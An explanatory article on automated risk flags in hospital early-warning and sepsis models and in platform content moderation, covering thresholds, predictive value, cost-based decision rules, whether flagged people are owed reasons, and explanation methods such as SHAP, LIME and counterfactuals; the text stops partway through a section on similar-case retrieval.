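# Explaining and contesting automated risk flags in medicine and content moderation

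## How automated risk flags work and who acts on them

An automated risk flag is software output that marks a person, post or account as likely enough to involve harm that someone should look or act. Hospitals use flags to find patients whose condition is getting worse. Online platforms use them to find threats, hate speech and images of child abuse among more posts than their staff could read. A flag usually goes to a reviewer, the clinician or moderator who decides what to do about it. The flagged person, the patient or user it concerns, may not know it exists. The operator is the hospital or platform that runs the system and sets its rules.

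A hospital might score its ward patients with three rules. A respiratory rate of 25 breaths a minute or more adds 3 points, a blood lactate above 2 millimoles per litre adds 2 (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen), and an age over 70 adds 1. At 5 points, the software alerts a nurse. A 74-year-old with a recorded rate of 28 and a lactate of 2.6 scores 6, so the alert goes out. It would have gone out without the age point, because breathing and lactate together add 5. No other pair of rules reaches 5, so the age point never affects whether the software alerts a nurse.

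A platform's software might flag this user's post as a threat: "Careful, this man is sending people 'I know where you live and I'm coming tonight'. Block him." The post does contain a threat, but the user is quoting someone else's words to warn others.

Automated risk flags in medicine and content moderation follow the same steps. Somebody records data, and software turns the data into a score and raises a flag if the score reaches a set threshold. The system sends an alert, a reviewer may or may not check it, and the resulting action affects the flagged person. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong flag, and anyone who wants to question the flag has to work out where the mistake was.

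### The record

Nurses often estimate the respiratory rates in hospital records by eye. In *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards*, Gonem, Stones and colleagues (2025) compared nurses' readings with those of a wearable sensor for 31 patients in Nottingham. Of the nurses' readings, 22.7% were exactly 20 breaths a minute and only 3.4% were 21. Nothing in physiology explains that gap. The researchers suspect that nurses sometimes estimated the rate, or counted for 15 seconds and multiplied by four. Under NEWS2, the early warning score used throughout the UK, a rate of 21 scores two points more than a rate of 20.

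A nurse who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can only record a multiple of four. Seven breaths become 28 per minute and six become 24, and in the invented hospital that one-breath difference changes the score from 6 to 3.

The sensor in Nottingham read an average of 2.5 breaths per minute higher than the nurses, with 95% of the differences falling between about 8 below and 13 above. Gonem and colleagues could not tell whether the sensor or the nurses were wrong. They also cite an earlier comparison in which nurses' figures predicted admission to intensive care better than automated ones, possibly because nurses adjust the number when they are worried about a patient.

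A value can also be old or missing. Unless the software checks the time of the blood test, yesterday's lactate result counts the same as one from ten minutes ago. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that the output show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

On a platform, the record is the post plus whatever else the operator passes along. The man's original messages would immediately clear the user, but they are in other people's inboxes, so a detector that receives only the text of the warning can't access them.

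### The score

The invented hospital uses a point score, the simplest kind of detector. NEWS2 is a real example. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a breathing rate of 25 or more a minute earns 3 points, as in the invented score, and the other points come from oxygen levels, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2's designers relied on expert opinion and left out age, frailty and laboratory results. A nurse can redo the sum on paper, but the score does not distinguish between causes. A patient who breathes 28 times a minute because of pain gets the same 3 points as one whose lungs are failing.

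A learned risk model replaces the experts' weights with weights that an algorithm fits to the records of past patients. eCART, a model for hospital wards, adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can use more measurements than anyone could add up at a bedside. It can also reproduce the habits of the hospitals it learned from, such as which patients got a blood test and why.

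Image-matching software can flag known images of child abuse without judging what a picture means. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each known image and compares every upload with the list. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) explains the two families of hash. A cryptographic hash finds identical files, while a perceptual hash matches images with basically the same content, even if their pixels differ. Perceptual hashes can therefore also match unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), a paper on cleaning a large image dataset, reports unrelated pictures whose 64-bit fingerprints differed by a single bit, including small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug.

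Those collisions come from a general-purpose hash. Platforms that look for child-abuse images typically use a different one, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, so the bee and the mug illustrate how collisions happen but don't provide an error rate for that work. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an attacker can construct an image whose PhotoDNA hash matches another image's. Hash matching only finds images already on the list, so platforms rely on trained classifiers to find new ones.

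A text classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled which words and phrases tend to occur in violations, then estimates the probability that each new post is a violation. It misjudges the quoted threat because the warning and a real threat share the words that most strongly suggest a violation. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often classifiers make this mistake on replies that quote hateful or false claims to rebut them. The toxicity score of Perspective, a widely used classifier, mislabelled 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech as hateful, and GPT-4 mislabelled about 9%.

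For hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of rebuttals when it had correctly identified the quotation as a quotation, and 15.8% when it had not. The warning post involves the same confusion between quoting a statement and making it, but the study's percentages do not apply to the post because the models are now old and the study did not test threats.

The newest detectors are language models that apply a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the arrangement. The operator joins an instruction, the policy and the post into one prompt, the model returns a probability that the post violates the policy, and the system flags the post if

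P(violation | instruction, policy, post) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. The operator can change the rules by rewriting a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of posts.

Implementations differ in what they hand back:

- ShieldGemma, which *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes in an audit of moderation models, weighs the model's "Yes" against its "No" and flags above 0.5, with no reasons in text.
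- Shieldstral, in the set-up of *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), answers ten separate questions about each post, one for each type of harm in the policy of the social network Bluesky. A harmless post therefore gets ten chances to cross 0.5.
- The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has a fast mode for front-line filtering and a slower one that writes out a rationale, so the operator's choice of mode settles whether a moderator receives any reasons.

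An error can come from the policy itself. If a platform's rule forbids "threats of violence" and makes no exception for quotation, a model that applies the rule literally will remove a post that quotes a threat to warn others. Improving the rule may not be enough. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written prompt cannot fully govern what a model does.

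### The threshold

Five terms describe how well a detector separates cases:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone.
- The base rate is the share of harmful cases among all cases, before any flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be correct. It depends on the other three.
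- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens: of the posts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are violations.

A score of 6 in the invented hospital is not a probability, so someone has to check how often patients with that score deteriorate before it can be converted to one. A ShieldGemma score of 0.5 means even odds only if the model is calibrated on the platform's posts.

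Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores over 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The six included NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score. They counted a patient as deteriorating if, within 24 hours of a score, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care.

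| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% |
| NEWS, 7 | 31.5% | 98.5% | 19.1% |
| eCART, 94 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% |
| eCART, 97 | 42.5% | 98.4% | 23.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 24.2% | 98.4% | 14.5% |

The values in the last column are low because the base rate is low. These figures imply that only about 110 of every 10,000 observations came within a day of a deterioration. At a threshold of 5, NEWS flags about 600 of the 10,000, and about 57 of those flags are correct. Raising the threshold to 7 loses about 22 of the correct flags and removes about 400 wrong ones. Statistics alone can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with making an unnecessary visit.

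The results also depend on whether they are counted by admission or by single observation. Counted by admission, the base rate of deterioration was 4.6%. A NEWS threshold of 5 caught 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated, but it also raised a flag at some point in 31.8% of all admissions.

The comparison has a possible conflict of interest because its listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, although the finding that plain NEWS beat the Epic index doesn't benefit that company. An alert can also affect the outcome used to grade it. If it prompts a move to intensive care, that move makes the alert count as correct, but if it prompts treatment that works, the alert looks like a false alarm.

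A model's positive predictive value can also differ between studies, even at the same threshold. At a threshold of 97, eCARTv5 had a positive predictive value of 14.2% in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* and 23.3% at Yale. Differences in the patients and in how the two studies sampled observations could both contribute.

Platforms make the same trade. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). An operator can make this kind of change without a new detector by raising the confidence threshold for removal, accepting more missed violations in return for fewer wrong removals.

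### The alert, the reviewer and the measure

Some flags only set the order in which people review cases. Meta ranks content for its moderators by severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, according to its transparency pages. Software also routes each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A ranking error can leave an urgent case waiting behind trivial ones, and a routing error can send a post meant as a warning to a reviewer who misses its tone.

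Other flags interrupt staff, as at four of the seven Yale campuses, where nurses on the rapid response team received alerts on a mobile device. Many needless alerts on a ward can lead to alert fatigue, in which staff become less attentive to alerts. Reviewers can also make the opposite error through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it.

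A flag can also trigger a measure before anyone reviews it. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the same systems may remove content when they detect a violation with near certainty and otherwise prioritise it for review. Most removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

Decision support assumes that someone still has to make the decision. When software removes the warning post automatically, the operator made that decision earlier, when it set the threshold for automatic removal, without having seen this post or any like it. A moderator who looks at the post on appeal is reviewing a decision that has already taken effect.

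On the FDA's reading of US medical regulation, an alert can stop being just decision support even while a person still makes the decision, if that person has no time to check it. Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA considers that unlikely when the task is critical and time is short. It therefore classes software as a device if it detects sepsis and sounds an alarm, or if it reads hourly pulse and oxygen values for signs of deterioration and alerts a clinician. The invented hospital's alert closely resembles these examples, although nothing happens to the patient until a nurse acts. Device status brings oversight but does not prohibit the software's use, and the FDA's guidance is not binding.

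Hospital protocols narrow the reviewer's choice too. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse whose patient scores between 1 and 4 decides whether to escalate. At 5 or more, the nurse still carries out the response, but the protocol specifies what it is: to inform the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment.

Meta is replacing its human content reviewers with AI. Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, citing Axios, reports that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. In Meta's tests, its language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. But some employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance and take down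 posts they should leave up, and that users find these mistakes harder to fix than before, according to Harrison Dupré's (2026) *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta's figures are averages from its own tests, and the employees' accounts are anecdotes. Neither gives the error rate for posts that quote a threat.

Because of the flag, the 74-year-old may get a doctor at the bedside, more blood tests, and perhaps a move to intensive care. If the recorded rate was wrong, much of that was unnecessary, and another patient waited for the same doctor. The user who posted the warning loses the post, and the people it was meant for never read it. The removal can also affect later moderation, because Meta trains its technology on its reviewers' decisions. If a hurried moderator confirms the removal, the warning enters the training data as an example of a threat.

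## Why an accurate detector does not by itself justify a flag

Suppose a hospital tests a detector on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of those 20, and a specificity of 90%, so it also flags 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14%.

Working in odds gives the same answer. Before any flag, the odds that a patient will deteriorate are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector flags 80% of deteriorating patients and 10% of stable ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 49, which is a probability of about 14%. The starting odds depend on the ward, even when the detector's multiplier stays the same. In a unit where one patient in nine deteriorates, half of the same detector's flags would be correct.

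Higher sensitivity would hardly help. A detector that found all 20 patients would still raise 98 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 10% of stable patients to 1%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise that share to about 62%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The detector is correct for 898 of the 1,000 patients, but software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 980.

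*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports almost the same result from real patients. The researchers silently ran a detector for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6%, and 14.5% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. When the researchers instead graded each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

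### What a reviewer learns from one flag

A nurse who receives one of the 114 flags learns that this patient deserves attention before an unflagged one. Of the flagged patients, 16 (about 14%) deteriorate, compared with 4 of the 886 unflagged patients (less than 0.5%). She still cannot tell whether her patient is one of the 16 who will deteriorate or one of the 98 who will not, because the 14% figure is the same for every flagged patient.

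The 14% figure stops being her best estimate once she knows something relevant that the calculation left out. If she recounts the patient's breathing and gets 16 a minute instead of the recorded 28, the risk is probably lower than 14%. If the patient has become confused since the last readings, the risk is probably higher.

Even without new evidence, the right percentage depends on which group she compares the patient with. In the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 13.7% for patients over 69 and 22.9% for those under 34. The value was lower for the older group, even though sepsis was ten times as common in it, because the model flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis and less than 1% of younger patients without it. A narrower group, such as older patients who have just had surgery, might give a different figure, but the figure becomes unreliable if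 the group is too small.

### The threshold as a judgment about costs

Although 86% of flags are wrong, the nurse may still be right to respond to them. This depends on how bad it would be to ignore a correct flag compared with responding to a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that the harm is real. Let C_FP be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to respond when something is (a false negative). Responding has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not responding has an average cost of p × C_FN. Responding is the cheaper choice when

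(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when its chance of being correct is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A flag with a 14% chance of being correct is well above that threshold. Visiting all 114 flagged patients wastes 98 visits, while ignoring them all means 16 misses, which are as bad as 304 wasted visits.

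The rule applies to each patient's probability, but the positive predictive value is an average over all flagged patients, so an operator who checks only the average can miss a group that should not be flagged. Suppose one of the 40 lowest-scoring patients among the 114 deteriorates, along with 15 of the other 74. The average is still 14%, but only 2.5% of the low scorers deteriorate, so the hospital should raise its threshold to exclude them.

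The rule also needs a calibrated probability instead of a raw score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 on the model tested did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

Deciding how much weight to give each error is harder than calculating the threshold. C_FN, the weight given to a miss, should include only the harm that a response would have prevented. If treatment prevents half the harm from a miss, a miss counts 9.5 times as much as a false alarm instead of 19 times, and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. The errors also harm different people. When a platform wrongly removes the post that quotes a threat, most of the harm falls on the user and the people she was trying to warn, but the platform chooses the threshold.

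Any threshold on a calibrated probability implies a relative weighting of wrong flags and missed cases, whether or not the operator meant to choose one. A platform that keeps a vendor's default threshold therefore accepts the vendor's weighting. For example, removing posts at 0.5 treats a wrong removal and a missed violation as equally bad, while removing them only at 0.95 treats a wrong removal as 19 times worse.

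### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis had occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

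At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

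Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly. Epic said that each health system has to balance misses against false alarms for each type of user. Thresholds do involve that tradeoff, but the choice of a low one doesn't explain the model's poor result. A higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

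Epic also said that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but had not received antibiotics in time. They amounted to one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Whether finding one such patient justifies 38 checks again depends on how the burden of checking compares with the harm of missing a case.

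The Michigan result differed from Epic's own figures partly because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

In later work, researchers looked only at scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture and found that the model's accuracy was around 53%, according to HealthITAnalytics. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, a doctor who orders tests because she suspects sepsis, and then sees the score rise, may take the flag as a second opinion when it is partly based on her own suspicion.

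Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model locally. The second version beat the first at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

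| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

At MetroHealth, the model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, yet a larger share of its flags were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A reviewer who knows only that the model is more accurate at her hospital can't infer that its flags are more often correct there.

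These results make the 2021 figures out of date for the second version, but many hospitals still use the first. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran it silently over 198,494 encounters and found no threshold at which more than half of the flags were correct. It offered a net benefit only where a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

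### Whether the flagged person is owed reasons

A doctor could know all of these figures and still be unable to explain why the software flagged a particular patient. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch. A well-validated but opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor cannot explain how the system reached this recommendation, so the doctor and patient cannot properly discuss it, and the patient cannot give informed consent.

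The argument behind the example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting on an automated output can impose a serious burden on the person it concerns.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious burden on a person owes that person reasons about their own case, which they can accept or dispute.
3. A detector's track record is a fact about many past cases, and it is the same for everyone the detector flags.
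4. Therefore, the track record alone does not supply the reasons that the person can claim.

The first premise holds for a mastectomy but hardly for a nurse's visit. Gerdes accepts that opaque software may be tolerable when little is at stake, and cites a Danish hospital that uses an algorithm to score knee arthritis and triage patients referred for scans.

Opponents mostly attack the second premise. Patients agree to take drugs because trials showed that they work, and few would say that their doctor wronged them by not knowing the mechanism. Opponents can also question the third premise to some extent, because an operator can report results for people who resemble the flagged person. Those results are more relevant to that person's case, but they still give a patient whose recorded breathing rate is wrong nothing to dispute.

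Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not require the software to provide the reasons. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the dispute and objected that many arguments for explanation assume that anyone using an opaque tool uses nothing else. A surgeon also has scans, a biopsy and the patient's wishes, and can use them to argue for or against the operation. The argument is much stronger against a platform that removes a post automatically, because nobody has looked at the post and the score is the only ground for removing it.

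### The case for validation without explanation

Blackman and Veerapen identify London as the leading proponent of the opposing view, that good evidence of performance is enough. He argues that doctors often do not know why treatments work, that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine, and that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories offered to explain its results. If so, choosing a less accurate tool because people can understand it would harm patients. Other papers in the review add that doctors use acetaminophen, metformin and gastric bypass surgery without fully knowing how they work.

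Gerdes disagrees with this view and quotes a blunter version of it, that hospitals should justify opaque systems "not by just-so rationalisations, but instead by their reliable and experimentally confirmed performance". This is close to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* takes a reliabilist approach to questions such as when a physician is justified in believing that a sepsis predictor is trustworthy.

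One strength of this view is that a validation study can show that answers are wrong even when the explanations for them sound sensible. In the Epic case, validation exposed the first version's weaknesses. But the comparison with drugs has several problems.

Drug effects usually carry over from one hospital to another better than a model's performance does. One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the first Epic model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The second version needed a flagging threshold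 of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to find the same share of cases.

Performance can also change over time at a single hospital, because the hospital can change how it orders tests or retrain the model, and the alerts themselves can change what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure a model's performance once its alerts affect clinicians. Change isn't inevitable, though. Dutta and colleagues looked for a week-by-week decline and found none, but over less than six months.

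Blackman and Veerapen rightly reply that poor transfer is a fault in the model or its training data, which openness about development can reveal. They are also right that explaining each output doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Variation between hospitals is a reason to validate the model locally, and to do so repeatedly, but only a weak reason to demand explanations.

A second difference, which is harder for defenders of validation to answer, is that drug trials usually test whether patients who take the drug do better, while the Epic validations tested whether predictions came true. The validations are weaker evidence of benefit, because a correct alert helps nobody if staff ignore it or were already treating the patient. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes from Epic's model. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts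 and reported 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis, but the hospital may just have started to recognise milder cases. By the standard for drugs, the model has passed an early test but still needs a proper trial.

A flag also differs from a drug because it is a claim about one person, and that claim may be false. A laboratory test is a closer comparison. Doctors rely on tests whose chemistry they couldn't describe, but they know what commonly causes false positives, and they can repeat the test or order a different one. This comparison supports using opaque detectors if the reviewer has some way to check an individual result.

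### Four separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from treating four questions as one.

Validation tests whether the detector is accurate. The second Epic model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it better at MetroHealth than at Michigan, and no fact about a single patient could confirm or refute that difference.

Whether a flag is correct depends on what happens to the patient and on how the harm is defined. If the 74-year-old with a score of 6 is stable the next day without treatment, the flag was wrong. Sepsis is harder to judge because it has several definitions. Among the same encounters at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 with sepsis under the definition used to train the model, 3,881 under the one designed for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting. A flag on a patient who meets only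 the first definition is therefore wrong under the other two.

A flag can be justified by the available information and still be wrong. If a nurse counted the 74-year-old's breathing carefully and the lactate result is recent, the hospital had good grounds for the alert even if the patient turns out to be fine. A flag can also be correct by luck. Suppose the patient's true breathing rate was 24, someone recorded 28, and the patient then deteriorated because of unnoticed internal bleeding. A nurse who had caught the recording error would still have been right to question the flag.

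The post that quotes a threat fails this test in a different way. The software received the words "Careful" and "Block him", which were evidence that the user was warning people, but the classifier gave them too little weight. If one friend jokingly threatened another in private and nothing in the text showed the joke, a flag would be wrong, but the platform would have reasonable grounds for it.

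Whether an action is justified depends on how bad each possible error would be, as well as on the probability. If a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for a visit is 5%, so a 14% probability justifies sending the nurse. If failing to move a patient who needs intensive care is only three times as bad as moving one who doesn't, the threshold for a move is 25%, so 14% is too low.

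The cost rule compares only acting and not acting, but a reviewer can often check first. Recounting the patient's breathing takes a minute and could move the estimate well away from 14% in either direction. Reading the whole post takes a moderator even less time. A platform can therefore be justified in sending a post to a moderator even when the score would not justify removing it.

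## What explanations of a flag can and cannot say

An explanation of a flag is information about what led the system to its output. It can help a reviewer check the flag before acting on it by narrowing the search to one reading or one phrase. An explanation does not necessarily justify the flag, which would require grounds for treating it as warranted. For example, software can correctly report that a fast breathing rate set off an alert, even though the alert was unwarranted because a nurse had miscounted the breaths.

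Hospitals and platforms can attach several kinds of explanation to a flag. Each kind answers a different question, and a reviewer who confuses the questions can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct explanation.

### Dividing the score among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a model's output into a share for each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP starts with the average output over all patients, reveals this patient's values one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the expected output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input i is

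φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out input i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in S and F, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

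In the invented hospital, 10% of patients breathe at least 25 times a minute, 20% have a lactate above 2, and 40% are over 70, and these traits are independent. The average score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.1. Learning that the 74-year-old breathes 28 times a minute raises the expected score from 1.1 to 3.8, a change of 2.7. If the lactate result is already known, learning the breathing rate raises the expected score from 2.7 to 5.4, also a change of 2.7. Because this score only adds points, the shares are the same whatever order the facts are learned in: 2.7 for breathing, 1.6 for lactate and 0.6 for age. Together with the average of 1.1, they sum to the patient's score of 6.

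Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. One of them is that an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof does not determine which output to explain. Age gets a share of 0.6 in the score, although it had no effect on the alert, so a screen that used the score's shares to explain the alert would wrongly list age as the third reason. Applying SHAP to the alert instead, coded as 1 or 0, gives an average of 0.02 and shares of 0.54 for breathing, 0.44 for lactate and 0 for age. Breathing gets 0.54 because it raises the chance of an alert from 2% to 20% if it is added before lactate, and from 10% to 100% if it is added after, an average of 54 points.

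The shares also depend on the comparison group. On a ward where 80% of patients breathe that fast, the share for breathing in the same patient's score falls from 2.7 to 0.6. Most practical versions of SHAP assume that the inputs are independent, which vital signs rarely are. The format of the data can also matter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping numeric inputs into bands. With three bands, about 5% of the total weight in a typical SHAP explanation moved, enough to reorder the middle of the list but not the top. Some explanations changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same.

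None of these calculations shows whether the record is accurate. If the patient was really breathing 16 times a minute, the share for breathing is still 2.7, because the software has only the recorded rate of 28.

### Testing altered copies of the case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, shows which inputs push the output up or down in the neighbourhood of one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

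L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g matches the model f on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original input, and Ω penalises complicated versions of g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For the post that quotes a threat, LIME would delete words and check how the threat score changes. Deleting "I'm coming tonight" would probably lower the score a lot, while deleting "Careful" might hardly change it. A moderator could infer that the classifier gave little weight to the evidence that the post was a warning. Platforms often display such results by highlighting words, with stronger colours for those that carry more weight. The highlights show which words affected the score, but the highlighted words would look the same in a real threat.

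The result depends on how LIME makes the copies and how large a neighbourhood it uses. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that poorly chosen settings can make the explanation capture noise, and that a linear approximation can misrepresent a model with sharply curved boundaries. When LIME deletes words from a text, it can leave ungrammatical fragments on which the model still makes confident predictions, according to *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026), and in clinical notes it often highlights trivial terms. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same note can give different highlights.

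### Counterfactuals and sufficient rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Software can find one by searching altered versions of the case for the version closest to the original that produces a different result. For the 74-year-old, a breathing rate of 24 would have lowered the score to 3, and a lactate of 2.0 would have lowered it to 4. Either change would have prevented the alert, but an age of 60 would not have.

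The nurse can use the counterfactual to decide which readings are worth repeating, but not how to make the patient safer. An opioid that slowed the patient's breathing to 24 breaths a minute would stop the alert but could make the patient worse. A flag also usually has several possible counterfactuals, so an operator that shows only one leaves out other ways the flag could be wrong.

Language models can write counterfactuals about their own predictions, for example that a patient's risk would have been low if their blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that these statements were usually true but described a much larger change than was needed. If the prediction would already have changed at 135, a reader who takes 110 as the boundary would think the original result much more secure than it was.

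A sufficient rule lists facts that were enough for the flag, regardless of the rest of the case. The Anchors method builds such a rule one condition at a time. It holds the chosen facts fixed, varies everything else, and stops when the output stays the same in, say, 95% of the variations. In the invented hospital, fast breathing alone leads to an alert in 20% of cases, but fast breathing with high lactate always does, so the rule with both conditions is sufficient. It applies to 2% of patients.

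For the warning post, a sufficient rule could expose the fault directly. If any post containing "I'm coming tonight" gets a flag, nothing else in the post could have prevented the removal, including the words "Careful" and "Block him". But the rule depends on the variations used to derive it, and if none of them puts the phrase in a warning, the method cannot show whether a warning makes a difference. Meeting a rule that is sufficient for a flag also does not mean that harm will follow, since many of the patients who meet it may never deteriorate.

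### Similar cases and policy clauses

A system can also show the reviewer how similar earlier cases turned out. It converts each case into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the lists, and retrieves the nearest cases with their outcomes. The difficulty is deciding how to measure similarity. If the system compares wording, the closest matches to the warning post are probably real threats.

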